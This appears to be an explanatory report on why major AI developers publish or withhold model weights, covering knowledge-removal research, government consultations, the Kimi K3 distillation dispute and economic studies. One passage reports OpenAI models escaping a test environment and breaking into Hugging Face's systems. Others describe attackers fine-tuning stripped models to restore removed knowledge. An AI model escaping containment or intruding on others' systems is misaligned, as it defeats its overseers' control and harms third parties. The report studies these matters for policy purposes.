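The researchers first tried this on a tiny model and two million children's stories, each labelled with a topic such as aliens. After they deleted a topic's module, the model did almost exactly as well on that topic as a model that had never been trained on those stories. They then trained a model with 800 million parameters on web text, code and scientific papers, with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Deleting a module worked nearly as well as leaving the material out of the training data, and it barely reduced the model's general performance.

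The most important test for open weights was whether an attacker could restore the removed knowledge, so the researchers fine-tuned the stripped models on dangerous text. GRAM resisted this about as well as filtering the data did. With a method that tries to erase knowledge after training, the model recovered nearly everything. A simpler technique, which adds small sets of weights to an already filtered model, did about as well as GRAM in the main tests. GRAM did better when the researchers removed the labels from half the data, which matters because no developer can label the whole internet accurately.

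GRAM produces both a full model and a safe one from a single training run, whereas a developer that wants only the safe one could filter its training data. AE Studio's *GRAM momentum edition* describes removing the dangerous compartments before release. A company like Anthropic could in principle publish the stripped model and keep the full one for vetted laboratories, but this would not protect its revenue against competition from the published version.

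The largest model in the study had only 5 billion parameters, and the researchers haven't yet worked out how to train a GRAM model to follow instructions. They measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could help with an attack. Larger models were still better than smaller ones at the deleted subjects, even though they fell further behind unfiltered models of the same size. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* warns that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge to separate. Hacking is an obvious candidate, because a model that can find and fix a flaw in a program has most of the skills needed to exploit one.

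Removing knowledge from a model also does little against an attacker who can supply it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), an earlier experiment, filtered text about biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models withstood 10,000 steps of retraining on dangerous text, far more than other safeguards had, but they could still use the missing information when someone gave it to them, for example through a search tool.

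Roland and colleagues published their code, and Anthropic contributed computing power to the project, which looked for guardrails that survive a model's release. Three years earlier, Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, had asked the Senate to challenge open-source advocates to build such guardrails. Anthropic hasn't used GRAM in any Claude model and says it isn't sure it ever will.

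## What have the four companies asked governments to do about open weights?

In October 2023, three months after Amodei's Senate testimony, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that required the Commerce Department to study powerful models with public weights. The order covered general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could seriously help someone build a weapon or hack computers, or that could evade human control. The department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, asked for comments in February 2024 and received 332. Meta, Google and OpenAI sent theirs in March.

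Anthropic may not have responded to the NTIA's request for comment on open model weights. It doesn't appear in the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC*, which summarises the comments of twelve companies, but neither does OpenAI, which did respond.

None of the three companies asked NTIA to restrict the open models that already existed. They disagreed about stronger ones.

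### What they told NTIA

Of the four companies, Meta wanted the least regulation. Meta (2024) urged the government to "minimize restrictive limitations" on open models and warned that if American developers held back, other countries would fill the gap with models that might not reflect American values. It compared such limits to export controls on encryption in web browsers, many of which the government later withdrew. Meta also opposed binding law for the time being, because there was not yet an agreed way to test models for danger. It thought rules should govern how people use a model, whether or not its weights are public.

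Meta also wanted the freedom to keep models closed. It gave the example of Audiobox, a voice generator it had shared only with selected researchers because people could use it for impersonation. It added that publishing a model might not make business sense "at first, or even at all", since training one could soon cost more than $1 billion. Four months later, Zuckerberg left that point out of his essay on open source.

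Google was much warier of the strongest models. Its *Response to Request for Comment* (2024) accepted that the benefits of many open models still outweighed the risks, but said developers would have to meet "a very high safety threshold" before publishing the weights of frontier models. It expected that some future models might be so dangerous that the government should presume against releasing their weights, for instance because they could speed up the development of hacking tools. One possible rule would require developers to first offer their most capable models through something like an API for an extended period without a major safety incident.

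That rule would have been little burden to Google, which already sold Gemini through an API and published only weaker models. Meta sold no access to Llama, so it would have had to set up a service or try each model in its own apps first. The proposed test also has the same weakness as Meta's later safety tests of Muse Spark, because a model's good record behind its developer's filters is little evidence of how it would behave without them.

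Google also thought that whoever is closest to the final use of an open model should usually be responsible for it, because the original developer can't check what others do. This is reasonable when an ordinary product is faulty, such as a medical chatbot that a start-up has built on Gemma. It does much less to deter someone planning an attack, who won't be worried about a lawsuit.

OpenAI thought developers of models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more should test for catastrophic risks and reduce any high risk before release, whether or not they planned to publish the weights. It would have exempted cheaper models, since testing could use up much of a small developer's budget. For open releases, it thought testers should also try fine-tuning the model for harmful uses, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss the following year. OpenAI described all this as good practice and supported the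 government's voluntary approach to testing.

The cost threshold is outdated. The final training run for the larger gpt-oss model cost far less than the threshold, so by that measure OpenAI could have skipped the tests it chose to run. Meta had warned NTIA about a similar problem, arguing that the computing power used in training was a poor guide to danger because smaller fine-tuned models could become just as risky.

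OpenAI also had some evidence that developers lose a way to stop misuse when they publish weights. With Microsoft, it had caught state-backed hackers using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 and disrupted their operations, which it couldn't have done if they had been running the models on their own hardware. The hackers could presumably have moved to an open model, though a weaker one. OpenAI expected today's frontier abilities to spread widely whatever any one company did, so it asked the government to prepare. It suggested giving the operators of power grids and other infrastructure early access to new models and improving the screening of synthetic DNA orders. These measures would help against misuse of any model, including a Chinese one.

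Some other comments were blunter. According to the Open Source Initiative, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told NTIA to be wary of claims about the risks of open models, especially claims from AI companies that wanted protection from competition. Databricks, a data company, wanted developers to be free to publish weights even for frontier models.

### What NTIA concluded

In July 2024, NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* concluded that there was not enough evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. NTIA assessed marginal risk, meaning the risk that open weights add beyond that already posed by closed models and other technology. Meta had asked for the same comparison.

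NTIA recommended that the government monitor the risks of open weights. Officials would collect evidence about what models can do, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if a model crossed one. Restricting access to weights would remain an option. NTIA admitted that the government didn't yet have the capacity to do much of this.

In its report, NTIA uses the term "policymaking runway" for the time between a leading closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it. Because a release can't be reversed, any restriction has to come within that time. NTIA therefore wanted the government to test the best closed models for early warning of what open models would soon be able to do.

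Mozilla estimates that the runway was about four months in September 2026. In that time an agency would have to notice a danger, agree on a response and put it into force, which would be fast for any government. In 2024 NTIA gave Meta most of what it had asked for, but a policy of waiting for evidence gets riskier as the runway shortens.

### California and the AI Action Plan

California came closer to legislating with SB 1047, a 2024 bill. It would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut the models down. Meta objected that developers would be liable for what strangers did with their open models and would stop releasing them. Meta still opposed the bill after legislators limited the shutdown requirement to copies the developer controlled and made anyone who spent at least $10 million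 fine-tuning a model responsible for the result.

The amendments removed a duty that no open developer could have met, but the original developer would still have been responsible for a cheap fine-tune that removed its model's refusals. Open weights mattered less to the other companies. OpenAI opposed the bill mainly because it wanted federal rules. Anthropic obtained some changes and then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

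In March 2025, the Trump administration collected proposals for its AI Action Plan. OpenAI described DeepSeek as state-controlled and wanted allied countries to ban Chinese models that threatened privacy or security, though it later said it wasn't trying to stop people from using models like DeepSeek's. Anthropic asked for tighter chip controls and for the government to be able to test any powerful model, American or foreign, for national security risks. The plan was published that July, 13 days before OpenAI released gpt-oss. It encouraged open weights and let developers decide whether to release them.

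### Kimi K3

The administration was enthusiastic about open models, but not about Chinese ones that it thought had copied American work. On 23 April 2026, the White House accused China of taking American labs' intellectual property on an industrial scale, according to Reuters' *White House Accuses China of Industrial-Scale Distilling of AI Models* (2026). American companies suspected that Chinese developers were using thousands of fake accounts to collect answers from their models.

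On Thursday 16 July, the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than three times as many as Muse Spark Open, and Moonshot said that only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were better overall, according to Quartz (2026). K3 beat both of them in blind tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that people see). It also cost roughly 40% less, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Moonshot promised to publish the full weights on 27 July, which gave policymakers in Washington eleven days to debate the model before anyone outside the company could download it.

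David Sacks, who still advised President Trump on science and technology, cited K3 as a reason to leave American developers alone. He argued that other countries wouldn't follow American rules, and that the United States would lose the race if it slowed itself down. Other officials wanted to act against the Chinese developers. On 21 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on Fox Business that the government could sanction overseas models that were "stealing from our great companies". He also wanted Chinese models to meet the same standards as American ones, although Axios noted that there were no detailed safety standards for American models yet.

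On Wednesday 22 July, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made the accusation specific, writing on X that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3. As quoted in the Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology*, he said an internal platform let Moonshot switch quickly between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection.

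Moonshot denied the distillation charge, according to TechRadar. China's Ministry of Commerce also rejected it, adding that distillation is common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right. The best evidence would be Anthropic's records of who sent which requests, but those might not show what the customer did with the answers.

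Also on 22 July, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Axios wrote in its headline that the two companies had united "against open models", which overstated OpenAI's position. OpenAI's spokesperson told Axios that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness" and that the country needed a national framework for evaluating new models quickly and managing their risks. OpenAI hadn't explained how open models would fit into that framework.

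Anthropic also wanted stricter state regulation than OpenAI did. It had endorsed a Massachusetts bill that would have required independent tests for catastrophic risk every six months, with public reports and penalties for violations. OpenAI endorsed a version without those requirements.

By then the administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, describes the administration's aims as preventing a crippling cyberattack and keeping the American lead. On 23 July she and other journalists asked OpenAI's Greg Brockman about a ban. He replied that OpenAI believed in access and that "having more models is a good thing", but did not say outright that he opposed a ban.

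### The letter of 24 July

The next day, Nvidia and Microsoft led a group of companies in publishing the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared in his first post on X. Shepard (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, notes that the letter mentions neither China nor Moonshot, although officials had raised the idea of a crackdown only after K3 appeared. The omission made it easier for companies to sign, because they could defend open weights as an American strength without stating in writing that Americans should be free to use Chinese models. Michele Catasta, president of Replit, which signed the letter and builds coding tools on other companies' models, did defend that freedom. He told Forlini that a ban would set an awful precedent and that Chinese models put welcome pressure on prices.

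The letter's economic case is that most work doesn't need the best model. A business could pay frontier prices only for its hardest problems and run cheaper, specialised models for the rest. The signatories also argue that open weights create competition among cloud services, chips and applications as well as among developers.

They admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but argue against prohibiting them, because defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use and because relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure.

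An incident that month gave them a good example. OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* reports that when Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs, commercial closed models refused for security reasons, so the company used open models on its own machines. But closed developers could solve the refusals by giving verified defenders a less restricted version, so the incident only partly supports publishing weights.

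The signatories ask policymakers for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, and for public investment in shared datasets, tools and tests. They also ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models", a phrase that does not specify when a restriction would stop being premature. A company could therefore sign and still support limits on a model that tests had shown to be dangerous.

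As Willison (2026) remarked in *Open letters about AI development*, the signatories' defence of distillation is more surprising, because officials were calling it theft that same week. The signatories describe it as a widely used way to improve and evaluate models, and part of a long tradition of building on earlier technology. They want the law to deal separately with "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models". That distinction probably made it possible for OpenAI, which had itself been warning about distillation, to sign. But the signatories don't say what makes distillation unlawful, which was the main question about K3. Training on a supplier's outputs might break its terms of service, but it isn't obvious that this should count as theft.

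### Who signed, and when

Meta signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* at launch. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, counted 25 signatories on the afternoon of 24 July and noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were missing. OpenAI had signed by 25 July, when Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) listed it among 32 signatories. Google had signed by the end of that weekend. The number of signatories grew to 77 around the time of Amodei's reply on 27 July (PPC Land), 235 on 2 August (Willison) and more than 270 on 3 August (Microsoft's copy).

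| Date in 2026 | Signatories | Which of the four had signed |
|---|---|---|
| 24 July | 25 | Meta |
| 25 July | 32 | Meta, OpenAI |
| About 27 July | 77 | Meta, OpenAI, Google |
| 2 August | 235 | Meta, OpenAI, Google |
| 3 August | More than 270 | Meta, OpenAI, Google |

Anthropic never signed, and Amodei published his own position instead. Sacks wrote on X that the company wouldn't stop until it had managed to "kneecap open source", according to The Next Web.

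The letter's requests are all for policymakers. Signatories endorsed its opinions but did not promise to publish a model, share data or pay for anything. OpenAI could sign without planning a successor to gpt-oss, and Google could sign while keeping Gemini closed.

Signing the letter was still a change of emphasis for Google. In 2024 it had told NTIA that some future models might call for a presumption against open release, and gave hacking ability as an example. In July 2026, when models had become far better at hacking, it signed a letter that treats openness as one of the most important routes to security. The two positions are compatible if Google thinks models that dangerous don't exist yet. Hassabis published a proposal for testing models before release that same month, which suggests that he, at least, still had the earlier worry.

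OpenAI's signature is harder to reconcile with its March 2025 request about Chinese models. Forlini suggests that by 2026 OpenAI was more worried about the government deciding which models companies may offer. OpenAI had to work closely with officials before launching GPT-5.6 Sol in late June, a few weeks after the government had in effect forced two of Anthropic's models off the market. Banning Kimi would have removed a competitor, but it would also have made such intervention more normal.

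### What the government did

Bessent answered the campaign on X by writing that he supported open-source AI, but that "open source is not open season on American IP". He wrote that companies that carried out covert, large-scale distillation could face sanctions or be put on the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may export to a foreign firm. A listing could make it harder for Moonshot to buy chips, but wouldn't in itself stop an American from downloading K3. Treasury sanctions can go further and forbid Americans to do business with a company, which might deter the hosts that run its models. Neither measure would delete the copies people already had. By 28 July, Forlini was describing K3 as free to download.

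On the same day, she cited a report by The Information that the administration had nearly finished a framework under which AI companies would submit their most advanced models for government review before release. The framework would be voluntary, though it was unclear how the government would enforce it. It would do little about Chinese models, but it could matter a great deal for an American open release because officials could examine the model while the developer could still hold back the weights. In August, Amodei and Sacks were still arguing about whether a mandatory testing agency should exist.

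No general ban on publishing weights followed. Meta released Muse Spark Open in October 2026, and Google released CellGemma in December. The June order against Anthropic's models worked only because the models were closed. If officials came to fear an American open model as much as they feared those, they would have to act before its developer published the weights.

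## Do safety reasons or commercial interests better explain the changes?

A company that withholds a model and calls it dangerous may be telling the truth, protecting its sales, or both. Four explanations account for most of what OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic have done with their weights since 2019, and they lead to different predictions.

- Danger: a company withholds a model when it judges that the weights would help people do serious harm, whatever the model earns. It should get stricter as models improve, and lose interest in guarding a model once equally capable weights are public.
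- Revenue: a company withholds the models it sells and publishes the ones that help it sell something else.
- Position: companies that trail the frontier publish and companies that lead don't, so a company changes course when its rank changes.
- Chinese competition: American companies publish more after a strong Chinese release, and at about the same time as each other.

Several of these explanations can apply to one decision. A company may also sincerely believe a model is dangerous, even if it would have kept the model private for commercial reasons anyway.

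### What a company gets for giving a model away

Publishing weights can reduce a company's sales, so the company needs some other gain. The usual gain is higher sales of complementary products, because people buy more of them when the model is free. Greg Brockman suggested this when he described gpt-oss. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) reviews earlier research on why firms give away software and finds that this is the main explanation.

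Nvidia, which helped lead the July 2026 letter on open weights, is a clearer example of commercial interest than any of the four companies. It sells chips, which anyone running an open model needs. Forlini adds that OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to depend less on Nvidia, so users of open models could become its main customers. Nvidia is also reportedly building open models. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* says that Nvidia can offer them cheaply because it makes its money on chips, and that this could push down Anthropic's prices.

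Releasing a model for free can increase demand for a company's other products. Meta sells advertising, and Google sells both advertising and rented computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic have much less to gain this way, since their models are most of what they sell.

Releasing a free model also discourages new competitors, which was one of Sam Altman's aims in 2022 when he proposed releasing a model before Stability AI could. But it also hurts the company that releases it if that company sells anything similarly capable.

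Setting a standard takes longer to produce a commercial return. *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that companies that handed AI software to the Linux Foundation wanted wider adoption, faster improvement and influence over industry standards. Some of the study's participants suspected that Meta had donated PyTorch to end its old rivalry with Google's TensorFlow. That study covers software, not weights, but a Meta employee interviewed for *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) described a similar aim for Llama, which Meta was promoting on other companies' phones, augmented-reality glasses and medical devices. Alibaba may have made the most progress towards setting a standard. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) cites a count of more than 150,000 published models derived from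 Alibaba's Qwen.

Openness also helps with recruiting, as Mark Zuckerberg told investors. That benefit probably mattered more in 2019 than in 2025, when Meta staffed an expensive new lab while warning that it would choose its releases carefully.

The law can also make releasing open weights more commercially attractive. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) points out that the EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some disclosure and documentation requirements, but not if the developer makes money from the models. This exemption favours companies that earn their money from other sources.

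### Two companies, one model

Suppose two companies have trained equally good models (all numbers here are invented). Company A sells $10 billion of access to its model a year and would lose 10% of those sales by publishing the weights, as customers moved to cheaper hosts. Company B sells advertising, not access. Each would spend $50 million on testing, lawyers and support for the release, and save $100 million because outside developers would find ways to run the model on fewer chips.

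| Invented figures, per year | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Lost access sales | −$1,000 million | $0 |
| Cost of the release | −$50 million | −$50 million |
| Savings from outside improvements | +$100 million | +$100 million |
| Result | −$950 million | +$50 million |

Company A needs more than $950 million in gains beyond the savings before a release makes sense. Company B only needs to cover the cost of the release, which its savings already do. Their training costs don't matter here because both companies have already spent that money.

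Now suppose a Chinese developer publishes a similar model, and customers worth $800 million a year leave Company A for it whatever Company A does. Releasing its own model would then cost Company A only the remaining $200 million in sales. If the release also brought in $200 million from businesses that want an open model and paid services from the same supplier, Company A would come out $50 million ahead. It could therefore decide to release the model without changing its opinion of the model's dangers.

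Suppose instead that there is no Chinese model and both companies think their own models are dangerous. If Company A keeps its weights private, nobody can tell whether it did so because of the danger or the $950 million. If Company B keeps its weights private, it gives up $50 million. Decisions that lose a company money reveal the most about its motives, so this is some evidence that Company B meant what it said about the danger.

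The sums are larger for real companies at the top of the industry. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). At that rate, a 10% loss of revenue would be about $6.7 billion a year.

### Ten decisions

In this table, "revenue" includes earnings from complementary products and services. "Danger" appears only where a company withheld or delayed something, because judging a model safe allows a company to publish it but doesn't give it a reason to.

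| Date | Decision | Market position | Main revenue | Reason given | What fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2019 | OpenAI withholds the full GPT-2 | Among the leaders | No model sales | Misuse | Danger |
| June 2020 | OpenAI sells GPT-3 through an API | Leader | Starting to sell access | Funding, running costs, misuse | Danger, revenue, position |
| July 2023 | Meta publishes Llama 2 | Behind OpenAI | Advertising | Outside improvements, a common standard | Revenue, position |
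| Feb 2024 | Google publishes Gemma, keeps Gemini closed | Close to OpenAI | Advertising | Wider access, safety research | Danger, revenue, position |
| July 2024 | Meta publishes its largest Llama 3.1 | Close to the best | Advertising | Independence, standards, safety | Revenue |
| July 2025 | Meta says it will be "careful" | Behind, with a new lab | Advertising | New safety concerns | Danger, hoped-for position |
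| Aug 2025 | OpenAI publishes gpt-oss after delays | Among the leaders | Subscriptions and access | Access, democratic values | Chinese competition, revenue; danger for the delay |
| Apr 2026 | Meta launches Muse Spark without weights | Behind OpenAI and Anthropic | Advertising | Safety | Danger, revenue |
| Oct 2026 | Meta publishes Muse Spark Open | Close to the best with a closed model | Advertising, some access | Avoiding centralised power | Revenue, Chinese competition |
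| 2023–2026 | Anthropic keeps every Claude closed | A challenger, then a leader | Access | None directly, but warns of misuse | Danger, revenue, position |

A revenue motive fits eight of the ten decisions, a safety motive fits seven, and both fit five. The revenue motive does not fit GPT-2, when OpenAI had no language model to sell, or Meta's letter of July 2025. The safety motive does not apply to three of Meta's releases. These judgements are rough, and someone else could reasonably fill in several cells differently.

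Safety concerns explain the delay of gpt-oss better than Chinese competition does. Competition gave OpenAI a reason to hurry, and more strong Chinese models came out during the delay, but OpenAI still waited, saying it needed more safety tests. Revenue is harder to rule out as a reason. Because of the delay, gpt-oss came out two days before GPT-5 replaced the paid model most similar to gpt-oss, so the release put little revenue at risk. There is no sign that OpenAI planned this timing.

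The choice of model was easier to predict. In *Why OpenAI caved to open-source*, Goldman (2025) reported in April that OpenAI couldn't risk publishing a model that competed with its paid ones. Naveen Rao, a vice-president at Databricks, expected a model that was big, but not too big. His prediction, made without seeing any biology tests, proved right four months later. Rivalry with Meta may have mattered too, since Altman had just promised on X not to do "anything silly" like Meta's 700-million-user clause.

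Meta had almost no sales of model access to protect in 2025, and being behind its rivals gave it another reason to publish. Its caution that year should therefore be the best evidence that safety reasons explain the changes, but Mark Zuckerberg named no specific danger, and he was paying for a lab that he expected to take the lead. Safety also doesn't easily explain why Meta published a later version of Muse Spark in October 2026, after withholding the model for safety reasons in April.

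Danger could still explain the change, because Meta gave the October model extra safety training and Moonshot had published Kimi K3 in between. K3 was stronger and its weights were already public, so attackers had less to gain from Meta's. But K3 also reduced what Meta could hope to earn by keeping Muse Spark closed. A strong open rival reduces both the danger added and the sales lost by releasing weights, so Chinese competition influences these decisions partly through safety and commercial considerations.

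Google's decision to release the weights of Gemma but not Gemini does little to distinguish the two explanations, because Gemini is both more dangerous and more valuable. AlphaFold 3 is better evidence, because its terms exclude drug companies but not academics, which suggests a commercial motive.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have not released the weights of GPT-3, PaLM or the first Claude, retired models that are all weaker than ones anyone can now download. Danger and lost sales can no longer be much of a reason, so the most likely explanation is that a release would take work and bring little in return. This doesn't show that the companies were insincere when these models were new.

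### The gap between open and closed models

Both the danger of a release and the sales it costs the developer depend on how far open models trail closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this gap on a single index of ability. For each open model, he calculated the time between the first day a closed model on the market had reached the same score and the day the open model's weights became public.

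| Open model | Weights published | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 |
| R1 (DeepSeek) | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | 175 |

The lag grows until somebody publishes a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. The best American open model then, Ergo, was 177 days behind, so Chinese developers led American ones by about three months. Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models, so the real gap is probably larger.

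Across these few releases, the gap between open-weight models and the frontier did not steadily narrow. Llama 3.1 was as close to the frontier in 2024 as Kimi K3.1 Pro was more than two years later. The releases also show that Meta was giving away much more than Google, whose Gemma 3 was about a year behind Gemini.

The gap also varies by subject. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open model at hacking, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In biology, open models were close behind by August 2025. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), gpt-oss scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on practical biological know-how and troubleshooting.

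These figures give a company at the frontier a real safety reason to wait. Attackers would gain about half a year of progress in hacking if it published its best model, but little if it published one that was already six months old. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) analyzes this question formally and argues that the value of giving defenders a head start depends on whether attackers can find a substitute, how many defenders get access, and whether they use it. By that standard, the safety case for keeping weights private expires fairly quickly, unless the open models are already dangerous.

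The commercial case for keeping a model's weights closed lasts about as long as the safety case. On 1 September 2026, the top four models on the general index that Mozilla uses were closed and the next four were open. Customers can get the abilities of slightly older models much more cheaply, so a developer has to make its money while its model is still ahead.

### What economists have found

Habibi tested the commercial explanation on 86 language models. The study used each model's score on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, and subtracted the score of the best open model available when it came out. It then estimated how the chance of release changed with that lead, using this equation:

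chance of release = a + b × (model's score − best open score) + other factors

A developer whose model led the best open model by 10 points was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to publish its weights, and a 20-point lead would double that gap. For-profit developers were 14 to 18 percentage points less likely to publish than other developers. But Google, Meta and Microsoft were about 20 percentage points more likely to publish than other for-profit developers with similar models.

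Once Habibi took the lead into account, a model's own score made no measurable difference. This counts against the simplest danger explanation, because a more capable model should be more dangerous whatever rival developers have published. But a developer concerned about marginal risk would also consider the lead, so the results don't distinguish that developer from one protecting its sales. MMLU is also a poor measure of danger, and few of the models in the sample could have helped anyone build a weapon.

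Safety concerns are harder to use as an explanation for why large technology companies differ from other developers. Habibi theorizes that a company publishes a model when it owns a moderate share of the products that could use it. A company with few such products would rather sell access, and one that owned nearly all of them would gain little from outsiders' work. Meta and Google own many products, but these cover only a small share of what a language model can do, so outside improvements are valuable to them.

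Habibi also checked whether outsiders do more work after a release. The study compared about 6,400 contributors to language-model code on GitHub, excluding Meta's staff, with 4,800 contributors to unrelated projects, before and after Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023. Activity rose 40% to 140% more in the language-model group than in the other group, depending on the method. OpenAI launched GPT-4 less than three weeks after LLaMA, which could have caused some of the increase, but Habibi still found a rise, though a smaller one, using only data from before that launch. This supports what Zuckerberg told investors about the value of outside work, although more outside activity doesn't necessarily save Meta money.

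Xu and colleagues use a two-period theoretical model. A developer chooses a fee and a level of openness, a business builds a product on the developer's AI model, and a competitor arrives in the second period. As the business learns how to get good results from the AI model, leaving becomes harder. Openness helps the business build its product, but also makes it easier to move to the competitor.

The developer's best strategy depends on how much the business learns. If the business learns little, the developer opens up fully, charges a high fee and accepts that the business will leave. If the business learns more, the developer reduces openness to keep it from switching. If the business learns a great deal, it is unlikely to leave, so the developer can open up again and cut the fee.

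So openness can fall and then rise without anyone worrying about misuse. That looks like Meta's path from 2024 to 2026, but the comparison is loose because openness in this model covers documentation and tools as well as weights, and the developer still charges a fee. Neither Habibi nor Xu and colleagues include concern about harm among the company's motives. They show that profit alone could produce the pattern, but not that it did.

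### What investors know

A company can be sued for misleading investors, so it has reason to be more careful in a securities filing than in an essay. But its lawyers also list every risk they can think of. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares. As Zhou (2026) reports in *The China Clause*, it warned that rivals who distilled its models could make its products less distinctive, sell similar ones for less and copy their abilities without its safety controls. Publishing the weights would make all three more likely. Anthropic therefore had both a commercial reason and a safety reason to keep them closed, and it didn't rank the two in the filing.

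Anthropic has unusual freedom to put safety ahead of profit. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and the responsible development of AI. A trust whose members have no financial stake can generally choose a majority of the directors. These arrangements make it easier to defend a safety decision that reduces profit, but the duty to balance these interests doesn't determine which should take priority.

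Cheaper models were already a worry for Anthropic. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), published in June, Matt Rogers, chief executive of Mill, called the risk of businesses switching to them "existential". Two months later, in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the programming tasks on which Anthropic had built its revenue, whereas they thought nobody had used R1 for valuable work. Even so, Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter, when Kimi K3 came out, so open models were still more of a threat to its future sales than to its current ones.

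Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, depend less on fees for access to their models. Advertising brings in nearly all of Meta's revenue and brought in about three-quarters of Alphabet's in 2024. Alphabet's cloud division, which sells access to Gemini among many other things, brought in about an eighth. Lost access fees are therefore a weak explanation for keeping Gemini closed. Google may worry more that a competitor would use the weights to build a better search engine.

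Investors seem to treat open and closed releases differently. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) covers 23 open and 24 closed releases. Interest rates on long-term US government bonds fell by about 0.1 percentage points around a typical closed release and rose by about as much around an open one. This could have many causes. Share prices would test more directly whether open models threaten profits. American technology shares may have done worse around open releases, but the results were too noisy to be sure.

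### The case that safety decided

OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019, when it had no language model to sell. Dario Amodei, who helped make the case for withholding it, was still making a similar case in a July 2026 statement. He also opposed a ban on Chinese models in that statement, although a ban would have helped his company. Because the safety concern predates OpenAI's language model sales, it was probably not invented to protect them.

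The four companies also set written limits, and on the public record none has published the weights of a language model that it rated above its own danger threshold. By July 2025 OpenAI was selling a product that it treated as highly capable in biology. The model whose weights it published the next month fell short of that level, even after OpenAI trained it for misuse as a test. If OpenAI had cared only about appearances, it could have run a much weaker test.

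If safety reasons explain the changes, the apparent reversals are what a careful company should do, because the risk of publishing a given model falls as others publish similar ones and defenders prepare. A developer that withheld a model in April and published a similar one in October might have applied the same standard both times.

### The case that it did not

Commercial interests could have led developers to make nearly the same decisions even if nobody had worried about misuse. OpenAI stopped publishing its best models when it began to sell them. Meta published its best models while it wasn't selling any, but when it launched Muse Spark, it kept the model closed and offered an API to selected customers. OpenAI, Google and Meta now publish weaker models than the ones they charge for.

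The companies' own statements give weak support to the safety explanation. Altman saw little risk in a model of GPT-3's level in 2022, but OpenAI kept GPT-3 closed. The following year, Ilya Sutskever said competition was a more important reason for secrecy than safety. Zuckerberg expected stronger models to require more caution, but argued for less caution once Meta had them. The companies also set their own danger thresholds, so keeping to them proves little if they chose thresholds that wouldn't constrain them.

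Commercial interests explain the changes since 2020 better than safety reasons do, although GPT-2 is hard to explain commercially. They explain which models the companies chose to publish and when, whereas danger mostly explains what the companies ruled out. Both explanations could hold if companies withhold models above some level of danger and decide on commercial grounds whether to publish the rest. But outsiders have rarely seen a company apply such a limit by holding back a model that it would have profited from publishing. OpenAI may have done so for a few weeks in the summer of 2025, and Meta for six months in 2026, although by then Meta was also starting to sell access.

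### Why four companies can't settle it

A more capable model is usually more dangerous, more profitable and closer to the frontier. When possible causes rise and fall together like this, statisticians need cases where one changes without the others to separate their effects. The ten decisions include very few such cases. Anthropic provides almost no evidence because it has never published a model's weights, so there is no change to explain, and Google has followed the same basic policy since about 2021.

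The decisions also influenced each other, so these ten provide less evidence than ten independent decisions would. Llama 2 gave Google a reason to publish Gemma, R1 pushed OpenAI towards releasing gpt-oss, and Kimi K3 forced all four companies to take a position within two weeks.

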